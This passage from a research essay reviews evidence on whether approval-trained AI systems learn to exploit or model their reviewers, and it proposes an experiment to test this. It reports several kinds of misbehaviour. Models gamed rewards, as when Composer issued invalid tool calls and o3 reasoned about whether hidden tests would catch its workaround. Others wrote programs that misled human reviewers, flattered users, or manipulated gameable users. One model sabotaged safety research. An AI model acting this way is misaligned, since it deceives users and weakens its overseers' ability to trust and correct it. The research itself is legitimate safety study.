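Training on a narrow technical task can also change a model's behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming, showed one of the strongest effects. The effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure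 code as educational.

Anthropic's short version of *The persona selection model* describes a similar result with its model Claude. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. These behaviors didn't appear when the developers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Cheating without being asked suggests someone subversive or malicious, much more than cheating on request does. On this account, the training selected a kind of person who would write such code, along with that person's other traits.

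One commenter on *The persona selection model* objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed harmless after training on such code. The post's author replies that the training examples didn't look like ordinary mistakes, because they added vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The author also cites a cleaner case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. The commenter accepted that this was harder to explain away. It is also better evidence about the mechanism, because bird names are unlikely to teach a model the number of states.

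*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why models learn the broad change rather than the narrow one. In its experiments, a model could learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour was more stable and more efficient to learn. Experts the researchers surveyed in advance did not predict these broad effects of narrow training, so confident predictions about what acceptance training will select deserve some caution.

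These studies differ from acceptance training in two important ways. Betley and colleagues trained on complete written examples, which supply far more information than verdicts do. Their training also broadly changed the model's own character, but it may not have changed what the model knew about the people it was dealing with.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

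OpenAI believes that adding a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, but the model had already learned how to flatter from human writing, so a small shift in the balance of rewards may have been enough to make it flatter users.

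This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part, and it published no test of the thumbs data alone. A commenter on the persona post also doubts that selection explains everything about GPT-4o, because some of its more parasitic interactions with users may have had no precedent in the pretraining text. On that view, the model learned from its later training how to keep people engaged.

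The episode is a clear example of user approval diverging from quality, whatever its exact cause. Before the release, OpenAI's live tests suggested that users liked the new version, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had responded well.

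### A general habit or a model of the reviewer

Flattery works on almost anyone, so it counts only as a shaped output on the four-level scale. The GPT-4o episode therefore gives good reason to expect acceptance training to bring out general habits of pleasing people, but much less reason to expect a model of a particular reviewer. OpenAI said that a user's stored memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

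Pretraining could still let a solver learn a reviewer model from far fewer verdicts. In the earlier example with 50 reviewers, a solver that knew nothing about people needed about 60 patches per reviewer, or 3,000 in all, to learn who liked thorough comments. Suppose instead that novices like thorough comments and experts don't, and that the solver can already tell them apart by how they write their requests. It then has to learn only which group likes comments, and every reviewer's verdicts help it do so. About 60 patches in total would be enough, and the solver could adapt to a new reviewer before receiving any verdicts from them.

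This greatly weakens the sparsity reply for individuals, because the information about each person comes from their messages and code. The solver needs the verdicts only to learn how to use that information. How many fewer verdicts it needs depends on how reliably a clue such as writing style indicates a person's taste. A solver that assumed experts dislike comments would misjudge every expert who likes them, and would need those experts' own verdicts to correct the mistake.

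Each part of this process has some supporting evidence, but none of these studies trained a solver on acceptance in a technical domain and found that it had come to rely on a representation of particular reviewers.

Composer is the product most likely to have all the parts, because it comes from a general language model, reads its users' requests and code, and trains on their responses. Jackson and colleagues reported improvements averaged over all users, so the gains could have come from better code, a more agreeable manner or closer adaptation to each person.

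How heavily Cursor trains Composer also matters, because that training could weaken or preserve the knowledge of people it inherited from Kimi. Anthropic doubts that the persona account will hold as well for models given longer and more intensive training after pretraining, a stage that grew substantially in 2025. Composer has already had a great deal of further training, mostly on code, which may have weakened its general knowledge of people. The extra rewards for communication would tend to preserve the part of that knowledge that helps it work with programmers, who also judge its work.

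## Do solvers trained on human judgement learn what reviewers miss?

Researchers can test whether training leads a solver to produce faults that reviewers miss, even if they can't tell what the solver represents. They need tasks whose answers they can check without the reviewers, such as programming problems with thorough tests. They then measure, before and after training, how often outputs are correct, how often reviewers accept them, and how often reviewers accept the wrong ones. The last measure, the false positive rate, was 30% for plain answers and 60% for polished ones in the earlier example of two styles.

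If the false positive rate rises, training has led the solver to produce faults that reviewers miss. That alone doesn't mean the solver contains any information about reviewers, because a fault can be hard for anyone to spot.

### An illusion with no model of the viewer

An early case comes from simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the agent to score well with it. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the estimated chance that a person prefers the first clip is

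e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 0, the estimate is 88%. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the estimate to 84%. This assumption allows for random slips, but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a mistake of that kind. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Reviewers couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, so the team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

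This system seems unlikely to have contained a model of a person. Agents trained this way began by acting at random and had learned nothing from human writing. OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons the grasping task took, but the same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900. OpenAI counts these as 900 bits, which is about 113 bytes, or roughly one sentence of plain text. The illusion worked because of the camera's position and how people judge depth, but the agent only had to repeat gripper positions that people had preferred in comparisons, so its behavior was a shaped output on the four-level scale. The reward model was an acceptance predictor, but the developers had built it as a separate component for that purpose.

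The same method usually taught the agents what the researchers wanted. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

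The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. The true reward that human approval nearly matched therefore already left out something reviewers couldn't see.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with human reviewers on a programming task and a question-answering task. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a solver against a stand-in for human verdicts. In the programming task, a coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program had to pass them all to count as correct. In the question-answering task, a general model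 of the same size chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice.

The programming reviewers were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The question-answering reviewers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions. Wen's team paid reviewers more for right verdicts than wrong ones, up to $9 for a program, and didn't tell them whether an output was produced before or after training.

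For question answering, the team tried two reward models. They trained the general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and the task-specific one on people's verdicts about arguments for answers to the same kind of question.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
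| Reviewers' errors, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so the gap between approval and correctness grew by nearly as much as approval did. The bottom row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the same set of problems. Reviewers accepted about 30 out of 100 wrong programs before training and 48 afterwards. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers judged the answers less accurately than chance.

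Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained solver's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors. Nine of the ten programming reviewers made more errors after the solver was trained, which suggests that its programs exploited weaknesses most reviewers shared, so it had little need to distinguish between reviewers. The statistical evidence for programming is thin, with only ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

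Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On programming, the reviewers' confidence better predicted whether the program worked. The choice of reward therefore greatly affected how often reviewers missed faults.

### What the misleading programs looked like

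The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. After one program passed four tests, the reviewer was completely confident in it, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the tests that came with the problem, and the trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The reviewer caught the better program's mistake by reading it, because its clear structure showed that it didn't handle one condition. The reviewer couldn't follow the worse program, so they wrote three tests for it, and it passed them all. Reviewers also tended to look first for failures on unusual inputs,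 such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these mistakes.

The model's training contained no human verdicts on programs, so it had no verdicts from which to learn how programmers check code. Wen's team didn't have enough of them to train a reward model. In a pilot study, the team found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. It therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests supplied with the problem, counting a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it. This reward matched the reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as reviewers matched each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

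The researchers worked out how reviewers behave and wrote it into the reward, so the solver only had to satisfy the reward. Suppose a program works on small inputs and fails on large ones, and 9 of a problem's 34 tests use small inputs. It passes 26% of the tests, but it also passes every test written by a reviewer who tries only small inputs. A program that crashes on a simple input loses the reward, which may be why the trained solver made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the solver may have learned to predict reviewers' tests, but the reward could have shaped its programs in this way without the solver learning to do that.

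The unreadable style isn't good evidence that a solver models its reviewers either, because it can appear when no reviewer influences the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, with a program checking only the final answer. The solutions got longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though still correct. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that human judges with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Wen's team found no such harm when it trained the programming model on true correctness, so the effect depends on the task or the length of training.

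Wen's team also examined the trained programming model's internal activity, using a probe that other researchers had built to detect a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. The probe separated the sleeper agent's good and bad behaviour almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% where guessing would score 50%. On Wen's model it did little better than guessing. This is what we would expect if the model had no internal state that marked a program as a trick. But the probe compared the model's internal activity when it answered yes and no to whether it was a helpful AI, so it could easily have missed a different kind of state.

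### How much of the result holds up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on Wen's work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The question-answering passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. The language model GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions for Chandna's team and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut version. The reward model received the question, both answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

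In that setting, the solver and its judge usually couldn't tell which answer was right, so training could reward little except persuasive writing. When Chandna's team reran the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen's team had reported. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers, regardless of the question.

Chandna's team then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the solver and the reward model the full passage. With these changes, approval training raised the solver's accuracy from 49% to 72%, using the general reward model, which is built from ordinary users' preferences. When the team kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

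Chandna's team reports that reward hacking, or earning reward in unintended ways, disappeared even with the cut passages. But the team counts it as reward hacking only when accuracy falls while reward rises. The gap between how often reviewers accept answers and how often those answers are correct can also widen while accuracy stays the same, as it did in Wen's results. Only human reviewers could have shown whether that happened here, and the team didn't repeat the human study.

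Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in the earlier experiment, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna's team replies that those judges had other information to help them check the arguments, and that Wen's paper never mentions that they saw only part of the passage. The team accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but thinks flaws in the setup greatly exaggerated the measured effect.

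This criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna's team points out that the limit may have encouraged denser programs, which would explain the unreadable style without involving reviewers. But Wen's team also trained on true correctness, and reviewers missed far fewer additional faults in those programs. If the same length limits applied there, they can't explain the rise in the false positive rate unless the weaker reward also contributed.

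The weaker reward may be unrealistic, since few developers would deliberately train a coding system on only the two easiest tests. But it reasonably imitates reviewers who check programs with a few easy inputs. The experiment doesn't show how often developers train on such shallow judgements.

There is similar evidence from outside technical work. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, over 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48%. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). But persuading a customer is a task about people, so this result can't show whether RLHF would have the same effect on a solver that writes code.

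### Fooling a small checker and fooling a person

Kirchner's team also studied solvers that had to convince a checker, using a training method called a prover-verifier game. The prover is a language model that writes solutions to school mathematics problems. The verifier is a much smaller model, about a thousandth of the prover's size in the main runs, that estimates whether each solution is correct. For every problem, a prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. Both roles earn reward for convincing solutions, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

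Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other attempts in the same batch. The reward is

c · h · V if V is above 0, and −1 otherwise

where c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore earns 0.5 in the helpful role and loses 0.5 in the sneaky role. A solution that is less convincing than average earns −1 in either role, so the prover can't do well in either without persuading the verifier.

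Training runs in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the starting model and every earlier prover. The prover then trains against that verifier, and its new solutions are added to the mixture for the next round. The verifier therefore trains on the sneaky prover's best tricks, and over the rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a new one.

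The tricks also became subtler. In an early solution, the prover added 45 and 90 and got 110. In a later problem, two flatmates had to split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms, with each gallon covering 400 square feet and costing $50. The sneaky prover's only error was dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

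In the main human study, 75 people gave nearly 16,000 verdicts on solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the version trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

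People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but that result comes from a weaker pilot study with ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

If the pilot's result holds, a solver can get better at fooling people without training on human verdicts. The small verifier and the human judges missed the same kinds of mistake, probably because one wrong number in a long, orderly calculation is hard for any hurried checker to find. The prover may still have drawn on knowledge of people from pretraining. In the sneaky role, it was told to put a subtle flaw in an otherwise logical explanation without making the flaw too obvious, which takes some idea of what a reader finds obvious.

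The game also differs from acceptance training because the sneaky prover earns reward for being wrong. Kirchner's team ran another version much closer to acceptance training, with no roles and the verifier's score as the reward. In each round, the prover's accuracy on the training problems eventually collapsed, and the team stopped once it fell below 20%. The prover was getting high scores in ways that had little to do with solving the problems. This is an extreme case of the gap between acceptance and correctness, though the reviewer was a small language model.

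The collapse generally came later in each new round, as the verifier learned from solutions that had fooled it before. Larger verifiers, up to about a hundredth of the prover's size, needed fewer rounds before the prover couldn't cause a collapse within 8,000 training steps. A human reviewer who accepts a faulty patch gets this kind of correction only if someone discovers the fault and traces it back. The team found no significant change in people's accuracy on these solutions, but this came from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers.

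A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of similar size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. A prover that simulated those mistakes would have a model of its reviewer, here a language model, and not just outputs shaped by training. The experiment didn't look inside the prover to check for this.

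*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a method that trains a solver only for correctness, then trains a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The paper reports that this made solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy, but leaves testing with human readers to future work. The pressure to convince a checker would fall on the translator, so any model of the checker would be more likely to form there than in the solver.

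### Exploiting the rule or the user

The experiments so far used paid judges or stand-ins for reviewers. Cursor's Composer trains on the reactions of people using it for their own work. The two figures given earlier, for edits that stay in the code and for dissatisfied follow-up messages, come from the company's account by Jackson and colleagues. Cursor has a commercial interest in these numbers and chose which to publish.

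Neither figure measures correctness. An edit stays in the code if it works or if nobody notices that it doesn't. By this measure, many of the wrong programs that Wen's reviewers accepted would have counted as successes. The version that Cursor tested also responded 10.3% faster, and a shorter wait could reduce complaints even if the code were no better.

Composer also found unintended ways to earn reward. It works by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't count against it.

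Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and one discarded because of a broken call has no effect, which is equivalent to earning 0. (These numbers are invented, since Cursor hasn't published its reward.) Trying a task with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, so a broken call is the better choice whenever p is below 50%. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures, so they earn −1, which is never better than trying. Under the old rule, the best policy has to estimate the chance of success, much as Tab does to decide whether to show a suggestion. That estimate could depend entirely on how difficult the code is.

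Composer's habit, described earlier, of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits was similar, since a question couldn't count against it either.

One way to tell whether an exploit depends on the rule or the user is to imagine changing one and keeping the other. Breaking calls would have worked just as well with different users, but Composer would have gained nothing from it if the rule had penalised broken calls. Neither exploit fooled the users, who saw a command fail or a question where they expected code. Both exploited Cursor's rule for turning reactions into rewards, and neither is evidence that Composer had a model of its users.

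By contrast, the simulated hand's trick depended on what reviewers could see, and the remedy was to show them more. An agent that Christiano's team trained to play Pong exploited the reward model instead. That model had learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies. A person watching those rallies would have noticed the problem, and training on fresh comparisons prevented it.

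Solvers also exploit rules when no user is involved. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created practice tasks by deleting a feature from a codebase and asking the model to rebuild it, with automatic tests providing the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected reward hacking, and that the problem grew as the model became more capable. So when a developer finds an exploit in a system trained on human reactions, they can't assume that the exploit targets people.

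Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with when real users provide the signal, because users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted exploit acts like a bug report. This fits both of their examples, since broken calls annoy users and Cursor's monitoring would show a sharp fall in the rate of editing. The argument applies much less well to exploits that rely on what the user doesn't notice. If a program works on everything the user tries but fails on something else, the user doesn't complain at the time, and the company's figures look better.

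The speed of the feedback adds to this problem, because Composer gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a user may not run into a fault until weeks later. Chandna's team similarly distinguishes annotators, whose job is to judge answers, from users, who react to answers they want to use. The team thinks standard training on annotators' verdicts has shown little misleading behaviour so far, but says that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

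Jackson's team expects Composer's tasks to become longer, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result instead of a single edit. It calls this feedback less frequent but "crisper". Feedback on a finished result does show more clearly whether the whole task succeeded, if the user can tell. But Wen's reviewers had ten minutes to check one short program, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones after the model was trained. A user who returns to several hours of work across many files will be able to check a much smaller part of it.

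## Do trained systems tell one reviewer from another, and how would one find out?

The solver in Wen's experiment had little need to tell one reviewer from another, so the results can't show whether acceptance training produces reviewer models, the third level of the scale. Most evidence on that question comes from tasks other than coding, or from experiments that used automatic graders instead of human reviewers.

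### Recognising who wrote the data

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of language questions written by paid workers. They trained BERT, a language model, on each collection with and without a label identifying each example's writer. The label raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On common-sense questions accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

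BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. Geva's team trained it to recognize each collection's five most productive workers and scored it from 0 to 1, with missed examples and wrong attributions both lowering the score. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the common-sense writers but below 0.5 for the sentence pairs, a much larger collection in which the work was spread more evenly.

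BERT also did worse on science questions from workers whose questions weren't in its training data, by as much as 23 points compared with a random split. Those workers might have written harder questions. To check this, the team took workers who had written many examples, all kept out of training, and moved 10% to 30% of their examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, so the model had been relying partly on how particular people wrote.

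These weren't technical tasks, and the workers wrote the examples instead of judging a system's outputs. People's writing reveals far more about them than their verdicts do. In the Copilot records, for instance, naming the programmer added little. But a coding agent gets both kinds of evidence, because the person who reviews its patch has often written the surrounding code.

### Users who could be gamed

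Training on approval can make a chatbot treat people differently, at least in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process.

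In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like gambling or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

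The word "gullible" nearly identifies the gameable users by itself, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of character. The team suspects that mentioning gullibility had made the model more careful at first. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

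The colour version is clear evidence that approval training can tie a system's behaviour to who is judging. The model needed only a rule linking red to one kind of answer, not any idea of why people who like red would welcome bad advice. By the definition used here, that rule is a reviewer model, though a very simple one.

A system needs better clues to target a smaller group. Suppose encouraging a bad habit gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses from any other user. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds against a given user being gameable are 49 to 1, so encouragement raises expected reward only when the model has a clue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A written profile can provide such a clue, but a reviewer's coding style probably can't, at least for a trait this rare.

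The study involved no real users and no technical work. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who talks to the model directly. The same distinction applies to code, where a solver whose patches go to an anonymous pool of reviewers has little information about who will judge them.

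Targeting is also hard to spot from averages. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A model that misbehaved with every gameable user would still misbehave with only one user in fifty. To find this behaviour, a developer has to compare the model's responses to different users.

### Models that reason about their graders

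The evidence from technical tasks is mostly about graders, the automatic processes that score a model's outputs during training. A post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), tracks the written reasoning of the company's o3 model during part of its training, before any safety training. Reasoning about how a task was scored or monitored became more common, both on tests of alignment and on hard engineering tasks. In one coding test, the written reasoning covered whether hidden tests would run after the model submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround.

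OpenAI doesn't regard such reasoning as harmful in itself, and in several tests the model didn't misbehave more often as the reasoning became common. Safety training reduced it unevenly. The share of attempts with this reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on a coding test with an impossible task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% on a test about falsifying logs. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model reasoned this way about the logs less often or only wrote it down less often. In a sample of the company's own recent use of Codex, its coding agent, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations.

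In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness of grading in a different version of that model, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in words. In some coding environments, the descriptions often indicated that the model expected to be graded, although its text gave no sign of this. Usually the model seemed only to register that it would be graded. Occasionally it seemed to choose its actions to please the grader, almost always in environments where Anthropic had already judged that a model-based grader would be open to exploitation.

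The tool's output can be made up, so Anthropic checked it against a simpler measure. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and on versions that added that the code would be graded. They used the difference as a direction representing awareness of a grader. Activity along such directions was higher in the episodes the tool had flagged. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. Its approach to the problems seemed mostly unchanged, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

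A coding model had an internal representation of being judged, and that representation changed how it presented its work, though it may not have distinguished one judge from another. Awareness of a grader was also low in records of real use inside the company. When the researchers edited training tasks to look more like real use, the three habits became less common while awareness fell only a little, so something besides awareness was contributing to them.

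#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The closest precedent for testing whether a system models its reviewers is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. It measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

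The researchers added a second authority because their first attempts failed. When the documents described only one authority's taste, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities with opposing tastes removes this ambiguity.

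If R is the share of outputs with a given feature, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, other doesn't) − logit R(other wants it, grader doesn't)

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to finish the work. A late version of o3, again without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents said the reverse. That gives Δ = 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, and Δ was about 0.75.

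The team also tested three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The grader's preferences influenced the model more and more during training, while the relative influence of the other authorities barely changed. One of those authorities was the world's programmers, whom the documents described as more likely to merge code in the style they liked. Training with an automatic grader had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader, but not to the people who would use the code. Training may make a model responsive to whoever supplies the reward, in which case a coding agent trained on users' reactions would become more responsive to users. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this.

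Habit alone can't explain these results. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had not been rewarded for the new behaviour or given an example to copy. Its behaviour changed because its information about its judge had changed. Højmark's team credits Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a closely related method, in which invented documents instilled beliefs about what reward models prefer and the models generalised from those beliefs to matching behaviour. In both studies, the judge was part of the training system rather than a person.

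Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. That training raised the average effect of the grader's taste from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5, from which Cursor built Composer 2. The main evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

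### A test with two groups of reviewers

A laboratory could adapt this method to human reviewers and a coding solver. Suppose it randomly divides 40 programmers into two groups, Alder and Birch, to review patches. It sets Alder's review tool never to show how a patch handles malformed input, and Birch's never to show how a patch performs on very large input. Otherwise, the groups see the same things. The laboratory assigns each task to one of the groups at random, and a line at the top of the task names that group.

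The laboratory trains the solver on the groups' verdicts, then gives it new tasks, some marked Alder and some marked Birch, and runs thorough hidden tests on its patches for both kinds of fault. If the solver has learned which faults each group misses, faults in handling malformed input should appear mostly in the patches marked Alder, and faults in handling large input mostly in those marked Birch.

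The test is worth running only if the solver can gain from knowing the reviewer. Suppose both groups accept 70% of patches that handle malformed and large input carefully. If the solver neglects malformed input and puts the effort elsewhere, Alder accepts 76% and Birch, which can see the problem, accepts 40%. If it neglects large input, the rates are reversed. A solver that knows the group can get 76% accepted, six points more than it gets by being careful. If it doesn't know the group, it does best by being careful, because neglecting either kind of input gets only 58% accepted on average. In this example, the solver has no reason to neglect either kind unless it can tell the groups apart. The laboratory could check the rates beforehand by having both groups review samples of each kind of patch.

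#### How many tasks it takes

Suppose the trained solver mishandles malformed input in 10% of the patches marked Birch and 15% of those marked Alder. The usual standard for such a comparison is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). The number of tasks needed for each group's name is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

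where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 10% and 15%, n is about 685. A rise from 10% to 20% would need only about 200 tasks for each name, and a rise from 10% to 12% about 3,840.

The laboratory could save effort by giving the solver every task twice, once under each name. If 6% of tasks went wrong both times, 9% only under Alder and 4% only under Birch, about 400 tasks would be enough, because differences in difficulty between tasks would no longer affect the comparison.

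Training needs more data than testing. By the same standard, telling an acceptance rate of 76% from one of 70% takes about 860 verdicts on each kind of patch from a single group. A solver trained on a few hundred verdicts would probably learn nothing about the groups.

These numbers apply to one trained solver, and a single training run might link a name to a habit by accident. The laboratory would therefore need to repeat the training several times, and also run it with the names shuffled so that they don't indicate who will review, and with the groups' blind spots swapped. If the faults move with the blind spots to the other name, the names themselves can't be the cause.

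#### What the faults would reveal

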